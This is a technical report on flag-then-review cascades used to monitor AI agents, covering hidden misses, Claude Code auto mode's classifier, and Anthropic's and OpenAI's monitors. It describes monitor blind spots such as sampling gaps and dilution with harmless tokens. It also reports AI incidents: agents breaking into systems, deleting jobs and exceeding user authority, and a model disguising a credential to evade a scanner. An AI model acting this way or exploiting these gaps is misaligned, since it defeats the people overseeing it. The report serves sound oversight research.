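# Flag-then-review cascades for monitoring AI agents when reviewers see only flagged cases

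## How a flag-then-review cascade works and which errors it hides

In a flag-then-review cascade, an automated monitor scores every case and a person judges only those that score high enough, so the system can check far more cases than people could read. Banks looking for fraud use versions of it, as do medical screening programmes and companies that run AI agents. These agents are language models that carry out tasks by taking actions such as editing files, running commands and sending requests over the internet. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, report that monitors at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, one or two in every thousand, and that people review about 50.

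In this report, a cascade is any sequence of checks in which each stage passes only the suspicious-looking cases to the next. This greatly reduces how much reviewers have to read, but nobody checks the cases the monitor doesn't flag, so the operator's records don't show which of those were harmful.

### One action, from score to outcome

An action counts as harmful here if a careful, fully informed reviewer would have stopped or escalated it. For example, it would be harmful if an agent that a programmer had asked to repair a failing software test found a file of another team's passwords partway through and copied it to an outside server.

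The action reaches the monitor only if someone has connected this agent's logs to it. The first-stage monitor, often itself a language model, then scores the action, say 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. (Some monitors score single actions. Others score the trajectory, the whole sequence of an agent's steps on one task.) The score is above the operator's threshold of 0.85, so the action becomes a flag. In some cascades a second-stage filter, another automated check, re-examines the flags and discards some before a person sees them. If this flag survives, it goes to the reviewer, the person who makes the final decision to uphold or dismiss it. Blocking monitoring checks the action before it runs and can stop it. Offline monitoring checks it afterwards, when the passwords have already gone and the company can only change them and look for damage.

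In practice, the operator chooses the 0.85 threshold based on the size of the review team rather than how many false alarms are tolerable for each real catch, according to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026). If the team can read 5,000 flags a week, the operator adjusts the threshold until the monitor produces about that many. This can fail when many harmless actions share the monitor's top score. If 1% of them do, any threshold that flags anything flags all of them. A million actions then produce at least about 10,000 flags, twice what the team can read, and lowering the threshold can only add more.

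The password theft can go undetected if its log never reaches the monitor, its score falls below the threshold, or a reviewer wrongly dismisses the flag. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes similar failures in a cascade that checked the practice environments in which the company trains its models. Automated monitors flagged environments with defects, such as tasks in which a model could earn its reward by cheating, and people reviewed the flags. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The monitors missed other flawed environments.

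In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for tests in which Claude had broken into real computer systems, and found three incidents. The search had missed a batch of relevant transcripts, which staff noticed only in August while assembling files for METR, an outside research group. That batch contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then ran a first-stage scan over about 481 million transcripts, which flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts in place of a human and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. That is some reassurance, but people had already found those four by other means, and the second stage never examined the remaining 472 million or so transcripts.

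### Two worlds with the same flags

In a hypothetical World A, a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a week, and 100 of them are harmful. The prevalence, the share of all cases that are harmful, is one in 10,000. The monitor's sensitivity, the share of harmful cases that it flags, is 80%, so it flags 80 of the harmful actions and misses 20. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags, is only 0.5%, but that is still about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless actions.

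So the reviewers receive about 5,080 flags, of which 80 are true. The share of flagged cases that are harmful, known as the positive predictive value, is 1.6%. This figure depends heavily on prevalence. On a test set of 500 harmful and 500 harmless actions, the same monitor would flag 400 harmful actions and two or three harmless ones, for a positive predictive value above 99%, because harm is 5,000 times as common in the test set. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, warn for this reason that nobody can read a positive predictive value directly off a study whose designers chose the ratio of sick to healthy subjects.

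Now suppose that reviewers uphold 90% of the true flags and, for simplicity, none of the false ones. They identify 72 harmful actions and mistakenly dismiss another 8. The cascade misses 28 in total, including 20 that reviewers never saw, so its overall sensitivity is 72%.

World B replaces 300 of the harmless actions with harmful ones of a kind that the monitor's designers did not foresee and that the monitor never flags. The monitor still catches 80 harmful actions, but there are now 400, so its sensitivity drops to 20%.

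| In one week | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 100 | 400 |
| Monitor's sensitivity | 80% | 20% |
| True flags | 80 | 80 |
| False flags | about 5,000 | about 4,998 |
| Flags that reviewers uphold | 72 | 72 |
| True flags that reviewers dismiss | 8 | 8 |
| Harmful actions with no flag | 20 | 320 |
| Sensitivity of the whole cascade | 72% | 18% |

Nobody could tell from the flags which world they were in. The 80 true flags might be for the same 80 actions in both. The totals differ by only one or two flags, and if false alarms arise independently, chance alone moves the weekly count by about 70 in either direction. Better reviewers would not help much, because even perfect ones would find 80 harmful actions in each world, and 320 would still get through in World B.

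The number of true flags equals the monitor's sensitivity multiplied by the number of harmful actions. Reviewing the flags can at best reveal that product, which is 80 here. That could mean a sensitivity of 80% with 100 harmful actions, 20% with 400, or 1% with 8,000. To tell these apart, the operator needs information about actions that the monitor did not flag.

An operator can know a monitor's false positive rate quite well and have no idea of its sensitivity, because reviewers see every false alarm and can count them. The false positive rate is that count divided by the number of harmless actions. Nobody knows that number exactly, but when harm is rare it is close to the total number of actions, which is a million in both worlds, so the rate is about 0.5% in both. The count also includes the 8 true flags that reviewers wrongly dismissed, but they inflate it by less than 0.2%.

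Reviewers are also more likely to complain about false flags than about first-stage misses. In both worlds, they read more than 60 harmless flagged cases for every harmful one, but they spend no time on the cases the first stage misses because they never see them.

### The same gap in medicine

Medical researchers met this problem long before AI agents existed, because the trusted check on a screening result is often expensive or invasive. They call it "verification" when such a check establishes the truth about a case. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) analysed a prostate-cancer study in which 403 men had complete results on three screening tests. Doctors advised a biopsy for any man with at least one positive result. Of the 221 men who tested negative on all three, only one had a biopsy, and that was because separate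 software had picked out something on his scan. The study has no direct evidence of whether the other 220 had cancer.

Calculating accuracy from the verified men alone overstates a test's sensitivity and understates its specificity, the share of healthy people whom the test correctly clears. This error, called verification bias, is extreme in a strict cascade, where people check only flagged cases. Every action confirmed as harmful was flagged, so the monitor's apparent sensitivity is 100% in both World A and World B. Every action confirmed as harmless was also flagged, so its apparent specificity is zero. Machine-learning researchers say such data has selective labels, because true outcomes are known only for the cases sent for review. Correction formulas can repair the estimates, but the standard one needs some verified cases that were not flagged.

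Screening programmes can estimate their misses without relying on their own positives by counting interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next one. The estimate is imperfect because some of these tumours will have grown since the negative screen, and some missed tumours will not have surfaced yet. The January break-in at Anthropic also came to light outside the search that had missed it, months after the event, because staff were assembling transcripts for METR to examine.

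### What happens when stages multiply

In World A, the sensitivity of the whole cascade was 80% times 90%, or 72%. Multiplying the sensitivities of the stages works only if each figure comes from the cases that actually reach that stage. The reviewers' 90% describes how they handle the harmful actions that the monitor flags. How they would have handled the 20 it misses doesn't affect the result, because they never see those actions.

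*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) provides data that show the difference. Patients in Oxford took a stool test for hidden blood, a possible sign of bowel cancer, and later repeated it. Ten of them had cancer. The first test was positive for nine of the ten. The repeat was positive for eight of those nine and negative for the patient the first test had missed, so its overall sensitivity was 80%. Multiplying that by the first test's 90% predicts that 72% of cancers will test positive both times, but 80% did. The correct second factor is eight-ninths, the repeat's sensitivity among the cancers the first test caught, and 90% times eight-ninths is 80%. Ten cancers are far too few to measure how good the stool test is, but the same arithmetic applies to larger samples.

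The simple product was too low because the two tests tended to succeed and fail on the same patients. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a gut infection in sheep, corrects for this by calculating the sensitivity of two tests in series as the product of their separate sensitivities plus a covariance term. This term measures how much the tests agree on diseased animals beyond chance. For the Oxford patients it is 0.08, the difference between 72% and 80%.

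Agreement of this kind makes the second test look better on cases the first test flagged and worse on cases it did not, as *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains. Disagreement has the reverse effect, so multiplying the two stand-alone sensitivities overestimates the sensitivity of the cascade. Suppose a monitor recognises only data theft, the filter after it recognises only sabotage, and harmful actions are split evenly between the two. Each check has a sensitivity of 50%, which gives a predicted 25% for the cascade, but the cascade catches nothing because the filter discards every theft the monitor flags. People multiply stand-alone figures anyway, partly because the mathematics is easier and partly because, as *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* points out, manufacturers do not usually report how their tests depend on one another.

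Adding a stage also changes what the later stages receive. If a second-stage filter in World A keeps 95% of the true flags and discards most of the false ones, 76 of the 80 true flags reach the reviewers. If the reviewers still uphold 90% of those, they find about 68 harmful actions instead of 72. But the 90% rate came from reviewing 5,080 flags, and someone would have to measure it again because the filter leaves fewer flags and a different mix of cases.

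An experiment with AI agents suggests that such shifts are real. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) compares two ways of checking recorded agent runs that the researchers already knew to be safe or unsafe. Either a language model inspected every action, or a gate that needs less computation chose which actions the model would inspect. Full inspection caught 81.5% of the unsafe runs and the gated version 72.8%. Many operators would accept that loss, because the gate also cut false positives from 11.8% to 5.9% and the amount of text processed by 69%. The gated version missed ten unsafe runs that full inspection caught. In five of them, the gate had passed the relevant actions to the model, but the model judged them more mildly or recorded too few suspicious verdicts to flag the run. The researchers could count these losses because they had also inspected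 every action, a comparison that an operator running only the gated version lacks.

### Three problems for anyone who runs one

World A and World B differ in their unseen misses, the harmful actions that were never flagged, and the operator cannot learn how many there were from the reviewed flags. Anchoring on the flag affects the cases that people do read, because a reviewer who knows the monitor's verdict may lean toward it. Pavlou and colleagues describe a similar effect in radiology, where a positive first test can make a reader search the second more carefully for disease. Threshold drift is a change over time in what a threshold catches, either because the operator changed the threshold or because the cases changed. The cases would change for a company that moved from World A to World B while keeping its threshold at 0.85.

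## How monitors of AI agents decide what reaches a reviewer

The monitor in World A scored all million actions. Companies that run AI agents rarely check every action. They exempt some kinds of action by rule, check only a sample of others, and often put a second automated check between a flag and a person. Any of these steps can keep a harmful action from reaching a reviewer, and Anthropic and OpenAI have published enough about their systems to show where this can happen.

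### Claude Code auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. It originally asked for permission before each action. Users approved 93% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and people who approve that often tend to stop reading the requests. Auto mode hands the decision to a classifier, a language model that can block an action before it runs.

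Most actions never reach the classifier. Auto mode has an allowlist of tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, and lets them run unchecked. Users can add narrow rules, such as one allowing a code formatter, but auto mode suspends any rule it detects as broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. Edits to files inside the project folder are also exempt, because programmers can review and undo them with version control. The classifier checks everything else, including operating system commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder.

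The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that outputs only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Actions that it clears run at once. When it flags an action, the same model gets the same input again, except that the final instruction is now to reason carefully before deciding. This reasoning takes more computation, so Anthropic uses it only for flagged actions.

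If the reasoning stage upholds the flag, auto mode denies the action, gives the agent the reason, and lets it look for a safer approach. Auto mode escalates to the user only after three denials in a row or twenty in one session, and it ends the run if no user is present. So a model makes the final decision on nearly all flagged actions, without individual human review.

### What the reasoning stage gains and loses

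Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary use, 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data where it should not go, and 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. The overeager actions came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic data theft missed |
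|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast filter, then reasoning stage | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage cut false alarms from 850 to 40 in every 10,000 harmless actions, but it also raised misses from about one in fifteen harmful actions to about one in six. It receives only the actions that the filter flagged, and it can only uphold or drop each flag. Actions that the filter cleared have already run. The reasoning stage therefore lowers sensitivity whenever it drops a correct flag, and it could raise sensitivity only if it also examined actions that the filter had cleared.

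The filter caught 93.4% of the overeager actions and the whole pipeline caught 83%, so the reasoning stage upheld about 89% (83/93.4) of the true flags it received. It upheld only about 5% (0.4/8.5) of the false ones.

Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 actions were dangerous. The filter alone would block about 9 of them and 849 harmless ones. Few programmers would keep using a tool that blocked about 90 harmless actions for each dangerous one. With both stages, auto mode would block about 8 of the 10 dangerous actions and only 40 harmless ones. The positive predictive value, the share of blocked actions that were dangerous, would rise from about 1% to 17%, but one more dangerous action would get through.

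In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, a user had asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the recorded history of the code, although the user had never mentioned that. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of each fix it found outweighed the benefits.

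Part of the difficulty is that the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, which might sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and tool results, which might contain an attacker's instructions. So if an agent tries to cancel a computing job by its number, the classifier can't distinguish a number the agent looked up from one it made up. The reasoning stage can't either, because it receives the same input as the filter.

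When Anthropic put the removed material back, the classifier did worse on the overeager cases. Misses were lowest when the classifier received only the actions, without the user's messages, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

### A stress test with unclear permission

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on cases where the limits of the user's permission are hard to determine. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, consists of 128 routine maintenance requests to delete old code branches, cancel stale computing jobs, restart failing services or clear out stored files. The requests vary in how precisely they name the target, how many items they might cover and how much is at stake. For each request, the researchers fixed in advance which items the user had authorised Claude to touch, and placed very similar items that it was supposed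 to leave alone beside them. Claude then did the work in isolated containers with simulated commands.

The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 went beyond the user's authority, and auto mode allowed 115 of them, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

Some of these misses never reached the classifier, because edits inside the project folder were exempt from checking. These edits made up 93 of the 253 actions (36.8%), and 51 of them were unauthorised. The classifier checked the other 160 actions, of which 91 were unauthorised and 69 were authorised. It allowed 64 of the unauthorised actions, a miss rate of 70.3%, and blocked 22 of the authorised ones (31.9%).

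The overall sensitivity is therefore a product of the stages, as in World A. About 64% of the unauthorised actions reached the classifier, and it blocked 30% of those, or 19% of the total. Even a perfect classifier would have missed the 36% that never reached it. Project edits are exempt on the grounds that someone can review them later, but Ji and colleagues argue that this safeguard is weaker when the edits happen in an automated session. The exemption doesn't account for all the misses, because auto mode also missed 17 of the 22 unauthorised actions in the branch-deletion tasks, none of which involved exempt edits.

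Half of the requests had higher stakes, such as those involving production systems. The miss rate was lower on these requests than on the rest (74.7% against 88.1%), but the false positive rate was nearly four times as high (34.8% against 9.2%). The classifier seems to have become more cautious overall without getting much better at identifying which items the user meant.

Ji and colleagues do not think their results contradict Anthropic's 17% miss rate. Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work in which Claude happened to overstep. AmPermBench deliberately places permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so nearly every decision depends on exactly how far the user's permission extends. The classifier had misjudged this in most of the misses Anthropic examined. Sensitivity depends on the mix of harmful cases as well as on the monitor, so a classifier that misses 17% of one mix can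 easily miss 70% of a harder one. A company that doesn't know which mix its own agents produce can't tell which rate to plan for.

The test was also fairly small, with one agent model and one run per request. Another Claude model labelled the actions as authorised or not, and agreed with a human on 44 of the 50 actions that the researchers double-checked. Reversing the six disputed labels would lower the overall miss rate only to 79.6%.

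That test describes auto mode as of April 2026, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier now gets more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, the share that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7% after the changes. The classifier also blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in a study where 1,053 paid testers approved most of them. Nobody has published AmPermBench results for the new version, and deliberately malicious attacks are a different test from a vague request to tidy up.

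### Anthropic's offline monitors

Anthropic checks its own employees' agents with offline monitors, which have more time than auto mode because no agent is waiting for their decision. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April with the model Claude Mythos Preview, describes two of these monitors, both language models. One reads only the agent's output, including the reasoning it writes before acting. The other also reads the prompt, which for an agent partway through a task normally contains the earlier steps. How much the monitors read depends on where the traffic comes from.

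| Internal traffic | Output-only monitor | Prompt-and-output monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The most common agent programs | All outputs with written reasoning | 25% of exchanges containing actions |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 5% of outputs with written reasoning | 0.2% |
| Everything else | – | 0.02% |

The prompt-and-output monitor also reads everything that the output-only monitor flags. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes the system again in an appendix. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, the sampling rates had not changed, and roughly half of the text from common agent programs reached the prompt-and-output monitor at some point.

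A monitor that samples 25% of an agent's steps can have a much higher than 25% chance of reading an action early in a task. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps, the monitor samples each step independently, and each prompt contains all the steps before it. The monitor will read a harmful action at step 3 if it samples any step from 3 to 20, which has a probability of 1 − 0.75^18, or more than 99%. It has only a 25% chance of reading a harmful action at step 20. If it samples 0.2% of steps, the chances are about 3.5% for step 3 and 0.2% for step 20.

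Anthropic also relies on repetition, because a model that misbehaves many times needs to be caught only once for people to start investigating. The company argues that if a model decides separately at each opportunity whether to attack, it will more likely than not attack either never or at least twice, whatever its attack rate. This is correct, because with many opportunities the chance of exactly one attack is at most about 37%, which occurs when the model attacks once on average.

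But at that rate there is also a 37% chance of no attack, which leaves 26% for two or more. So if the model attacks at all, the chance that it attacks exactly once is 37/63, or about 58%. That chance is even higher at lower attack rates. Repetition therefore helps monitors much more with frequent misbehaviour than with rare misbehaviour.

The first-stage monitors do well on most of Anthropic's tests. On SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which agents pursue a hidden side task, the prompt-and-output monitor flagged 94% to 97% of the attempts and about 1% of ordinary internal traffic. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking the system. About three-quarters of the medium-effort strategies largely failed to get past the current monitor, but it caught almost none of the attacks that used the best one. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to find and use such weaknesses unless someone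 describes them, so it has withheld the details.

Flags then go to a second-stage filter, which discards 95% of those from the prompt-and-output monitor. Software summarises the rest and picks the most worrying cases for researchers to read. If the filter discards 95% of the roughly 100,000 transcripts flagged each week, 5,000 remain, and the software selects about 1% of them, or 50, for people to review. So a harmful trajectory reaches a person only if it looks worse than nearly everything else from that week.

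Anthropic has little evidence about how many true flags are lost before they reach a reviewer. In one small test with planted cases, the second stage surfaced four out of five. The company had not run a similar test on flags from the output-only monitor, and it regularly changed the filters without measuring the effect on sensitivity. It knows of two real incidents that were lost, in which Claude Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The first stage flagged both, but neither reached a researcher, probably because Anthropic had designed the second stage to look for more serious dangers.

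### Traffic that the monitors never receive

A third deletion never produced a flag. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, an employee whose AI use Anthropic wasn't logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents with permission checks off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but can't confirm this, because nothing recorded what the agent did.

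Reviewers can also receive no flags because a monitor was off or its flags were not logged, and the empty list looks the same as when nothing went wrong. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on conversations with the outside contractors who give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people produced some 133 million exchanges in that time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the logging of their flags, so nothing from this traffic reached review. Anthropic later ran another classifier over the transcripts it still had. That classifier flagged 62 that were not part of deliberate testing, and reviewers found no worrying misuse among them. These were chats rather than agent actions, but an agent monitor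 could fail in the same way.

Monitoring also had a gap in tests of new models. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it only ran automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards. After the break-ins of 2026 came to light, Anthropic extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents. It also added a classifier that blocks attempted escapes during evaluations, ends the task and alerts a person.

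A first stage can also check every transcript but look for only some kinds of misbehavior. After those break-ins, the first stage in a scan of 481 million transcripts looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). That suited a search for break-ins over the internet, but it would have been a poor way to find an agent that wrecked files on its own machine.

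OpenAI monitors its own coding agents more broadly. In March 2026 it reported monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with most of the rest coming from custom-built or local setups. The main monitor, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads the full conversation, including everything the agent saw, did and wrote in its reasoning. Serious cases go to a person within 30 minutes. OpenAI also runs other monitors, including some older models, over the same trajectories. This should help if the newest model tends to overlook misbehaviour by copies of itself.

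The remaining 0.1% of traffic could still matter because it isn't a random sample. At Anthropic, nobody was monitoring the agents that deleted the jobs because they were in an unusual setup. If harmful actions are concentrated in such setups, a system can cover nearly all the traffic but a much smaller share of the harmful actions.

OpenAI's monitor also flagged every problem that employees had reported on their own, and others they hadn't. This is encouraging but weak evidence of high sensitivity, because employees can report only what they notice.

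### Single actions and whole trajectories

A monitor that judges each action separately can miss harm even if it receives every action. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example from internal use of a model designed to work alone for long periods. While working on a problem, the model found that other systems had privately submitted successful solutions, and it tried to obtain them. A security scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a login credential. The model then disguised the credential in several steps so that the scanner no longer recognised it. It wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

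Each of those steps could look acceptable by itself. If a monitor scores each one at 0.3 and the threshold for flagging is 0.85, it flags none of them. The operator could lower the threshold to 0.3, but then the monitor would also flag many ordinary steps, because coding agents routinely process text and run programs. The harm came from the combination of steps, so a monitor has to evaluate them together to detect it.

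Auto mode falls in between. It decides about one action at a time, but it can read the earlier actions and the user's requests, so it can detect a dangerous command that an agent has assembled in stages. It also checks the full history of a subagent, an agent handling part of the task, when the subagent returns its results. If it finds a problem there, it only adds a warning to the results.

OpenAI suspended internal use of the long-running model and built a monitor that follows the whole trajectory as it develops. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI tested it by rerunning a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved before. OpenAI says the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions and missed only low-severity ones, but it gives no rates. One missed command would have tried to kill every process the model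 had permission to stop on its machine. It timed out before it ran, but a careful reviewer would probably still have wanted to see it.

A monitor that reads whole trajectories can miss harm, because the harmful part may be only a few lines in a very long record. Anthropic's prompt-and-output monitor caught 87% of a set of difficult cases. When Anthropic added 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of harmless material in front, the monitor caught 63%. With another 200,000 tokens after the harmful part, it caught 32%. Anthropic considers this last test less realistic for its own system, which runs the monitor many times as a transcript grows.

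The unit of review also changes what an error rate means. Auto mode's false positive rate of 0.4% applies to each action. If false alarms were independent, a session with 500 harmless actions would have about an 87% chance of at least one. This is tolerable in auto mode because the agent usually only has to retry once after a false alarm. If every false alarm paused the session until a person responded, as OpenAI's trajectory monitor does, few long tasks would finish without an interruption. OpenAI made the first version of its safeguards cautious and has been adjusting them since to interrupt people less.

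The error rates in the table below come from different kinds of harmful cases and different units of review, so a lower rate doesn't mean the system is safer.

| System | Coverage | Stages | Unit of review | Timing | Published error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | Actions other than allowlisted tools and edits inside the project | Fast filter, then reasoning stage; the user only after repeated denials | One action, with earlier actions in view | Before the action runs | Missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions and blocked 0.4% of harmless ones; in AmPermBench, missed 81.0% overall and 70.3% of those the classifier judged |
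| Anthropic's offline monitors | Internal use, at rates from 0.02% to 100% | Two monitors, second-stage filter, ranked summaries, about 50 trajectories a week read by people | One exchange, then the trajectory | After the action | First stage missed 3% to 6% on SHADE-Arena; second stage lost one of five planted cases |
| OpenAI's monitors of internal coding agents | 99.9% of internal coding traffic | Several monitors, then a person for serious cases | Whole trajectory | After the action; serious cases go to a person within 30 minutes | No misses among problems that employees had reported |
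| OpenAI's monitor for long-running models | Limited internal use | Monitor pauses the session, then the user decides | Whole trajectory so far | While the agent works | No rates; misses in a small replay were all judged low-severity |

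## Deciding which cases to send: the theory of learning to defer

An operator who sets the threshold by the size of the review team fixes how many cases people will read, but those may not be the cases most worth reading. C. K. Chow worked on a version of this problem in the 1950s, and machine-learning researchers later took it up under the name "learning to defer". The theory assigns a penalty to each kind of mistake and uses those penalties to derive a deferral rule, which determines whether the machine's decision stands in each case or the case goes to a reviewer.

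### From Chow's rule to a cut-off

Chow's rule covers the simplest situation, in which a classifier either decides a case or rejects it, meaning it hands the case on undecided. A wrong decision carries a penalty of 1, a right one carries none, and every rejection carries a fixed penalty c. If the classifier is 95% sure of its answer, deciding has an expected penalty of 0.05. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, summarise the rule as deciding only when the classifier is at least 1 − c confident. If the penalty for rejection is 0.1, the classifier needs at least 90% confidence to decide.

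For a yes-or-no question, this rule sends people the middle of the range. The machine clears cases with a probability of harm below 0.1, condemns those above 0.9 and passes on the rest. A flag-then-review cascade sends people the top of the range instead, for two reasons. Missed harm costs far more than a false alarm, which pushes the lower boundary down almost to zero. And the operator usually doesn't let the monitor condemn anything by itself, which removes the upper boundary. (Claude Code's auto mode does have an upper boundary, because its classifier blocks actions without asking anyone.)

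Suppose an action has probability p of being harmful. A missed harm costs M, a review costs c, and the reviewer catches a share s of the harmful actions that arrive. If the operator lets the action through, the expected cost is pM. If the action goes to the reviewer, the expected cost is c + p(1 − s)M, because the operator pays for the review and still suffers whatever the reviewer misses. Review is the cheaper option when

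psM > c, or equivalently p > c/(sM).

If a review costs 5, a missed harm costs 10,000 and the reviewer catches 90% of harmful actions, the cut-off is a harm probability of 5/9,000, or about 0.00056. An action with a 0.001 probability of harm is worth sending, because letting it through costs 10 on average, while reviewing it costs 6, including the harm the reviewer is expected to miss. If the reviewer catches 45%, the cut-off doubles to about 0.0011. Reviewing the same action now costs 10.5, so letting it through costs less. A weaker reviewer should therefore receive fewer cases, even though more harm then gets past the cascade.

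This calculation leaves out the cost of harmless actions that the reviewer wrongly stops. If the reviewer stops 5% of the harmless actions sent for review, and each mistake costs 200, reviewing a harmless action costs an extra 10 on average. The cut-off for the better reviewer then triples to about 0.0017.

Even so, the cut-off of 0.00056 is far below what most people would call suspicious. In World A, 80 of about 5,080 flags were true, so the average flagged action had a 1.6% chance of being harmful, which is 28 times the cut-off. At these costs, the average flag is well worth reading even though more than 98% of flags are false. Some actions that scored below 0.85 were probably worth reading too.

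To find out which ones, the operator has to turn scores into probabilities. A score of 0.91 doesn't mean a 91% chance of harm, and the right conversion depends on how common harm is. The probabilities are calibrated if, for example, one in a thousand of the cases given a probability of 0.001 is harmful.

Good calibration is hard to achieve near a very low cut-off. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) studies a classifier that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warm enough on a given day to harm salmon. It assigns a loss of 100 to a missed warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to a review. With a perfect reviewer, a day classified as safe should go to review if the chance of an error is above 1%, and a day classified as warm only if that chance is above 33%.

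Yu and colleagues then compared two ways of estimating the chance of an error: the classifier's own confidence, as in Chow's rule, and a separate model that combined six kinds of warning signal. The separate model was slightly better at ranking predictions by their risk of error, but it sent 44% of days to review instead of 31% and cost more (0.567 a day against 0.416). It had to estimate risks near 1% from only 1,195 days, about 8% of which contained errors. The cut-off in the agent example is 18 times lower still.

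### Where the reviewer errs

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every rejection, which assumes that whoever receives the rejected cases is equally good at all of them. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, dropped that assumption and introduced the term "learning to defer". Their example is a melanoma screening model that is unreliable on tumours without pigment. Chow's rule would pass those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer.

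Madras and colleagues therefore score the whole system. For each training case, the loss is the machine's loss if the machine decides and the reviewer's loss if the machine defers. They prove that Chow's kind of rejection is the special case in which the reviewer's loss is the same for every case. In their framework, the reviewer may also have information that the machine lacks, such as the results of further medical tests.

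The same reasoning applies to the cut-off for agent actions if the catch rate s varies from case to case. Suppose two actions each have a 0.001 chance of being harmful. One copies a file, and the reviewer would catch 90% of harmful copies. Review saves 9 in expected harm and costs 5. The other runs a deliberately scrambled command, and the reviewer would catch only 30% of harmful ones. Review saves 3 and still costs 5, so the operator loses by sending it. A monitor's uncertainty is likely to be high for scrambled commands, so a rule based on uncertainty alone would send many of them to a reviewer who would miss most of the harmful ones.

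According to Yu and colleagues, sending a group of cases to a reviewer raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the machine on that group. On the river data, they predicted that the reviewer would need to be right 93% of the time to break even, and the measured break-even point was between 90% and 95%.

For rare harms, though, accuracy is the wrong measure. Allowing all 5,080 flagged actions in World A would be right 98.4% of the time. If reviewers uphold 72 of the 80 true flags, as before, but also wrongly uphold 150 of the 5,000 false ones, they are right only 96.9% of the time. Yet they prevent 720,000 in harm for about 25,000 in review costs. Each wrongly stopped action would have to cost more than about 4,600 to cancel that benefit.

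### Training a machine to defer

If the machine and the reviewer are judged only on whether they are right, the best rule is for the machine to defer when the reviewer is at least as likely to be right as the machine's most probable answer, and otherwise to give that answer. Training a model to follow this rule is difficult. The number of mistakes changes in jumps as the model's settings change, so training methods that improve a model in small steps can't minimise it directly. Researchers instead minimise a smoother substitute called a surrogate loss.

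Mozannar and Sontag treat deferral as one more answer that the classifier can give. A classifier that chooses between "harmless" and "harmful" gets a third output, "defer", and the three outputs are positive numbers that add up to 1. The loss on a training case is

−log(output for the true answer) − [1 if the reviewer was right, 0 if not] × log(output for "defer").

The first term falls as the classifier puts more weight on the true answer. The second term falls as the classifier puts more weight on deferring, but it applies only to cases that the reviewer got right. On those cases the two terms compete, and the balance depends on how often the classifier and the reviewer are each right about similar cases.

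Suppose that, among actions that look alike to the machine, 70% are harmless and 30% are harmful, and the reviewer judges 90% of them correctly. The loss is smallest when the outputs for "harmless", "harmful" and "defer" are proportional to 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, or 0.37, 0.16 and 0.47 when scaled to sum to 1. "Defer" is largest, so the case goes to the reviewer. If the reviewer is right only 60% of the time, the outputs become 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38. "Harmless" is now largest, so the machine decides. Both decisions match the best rule.

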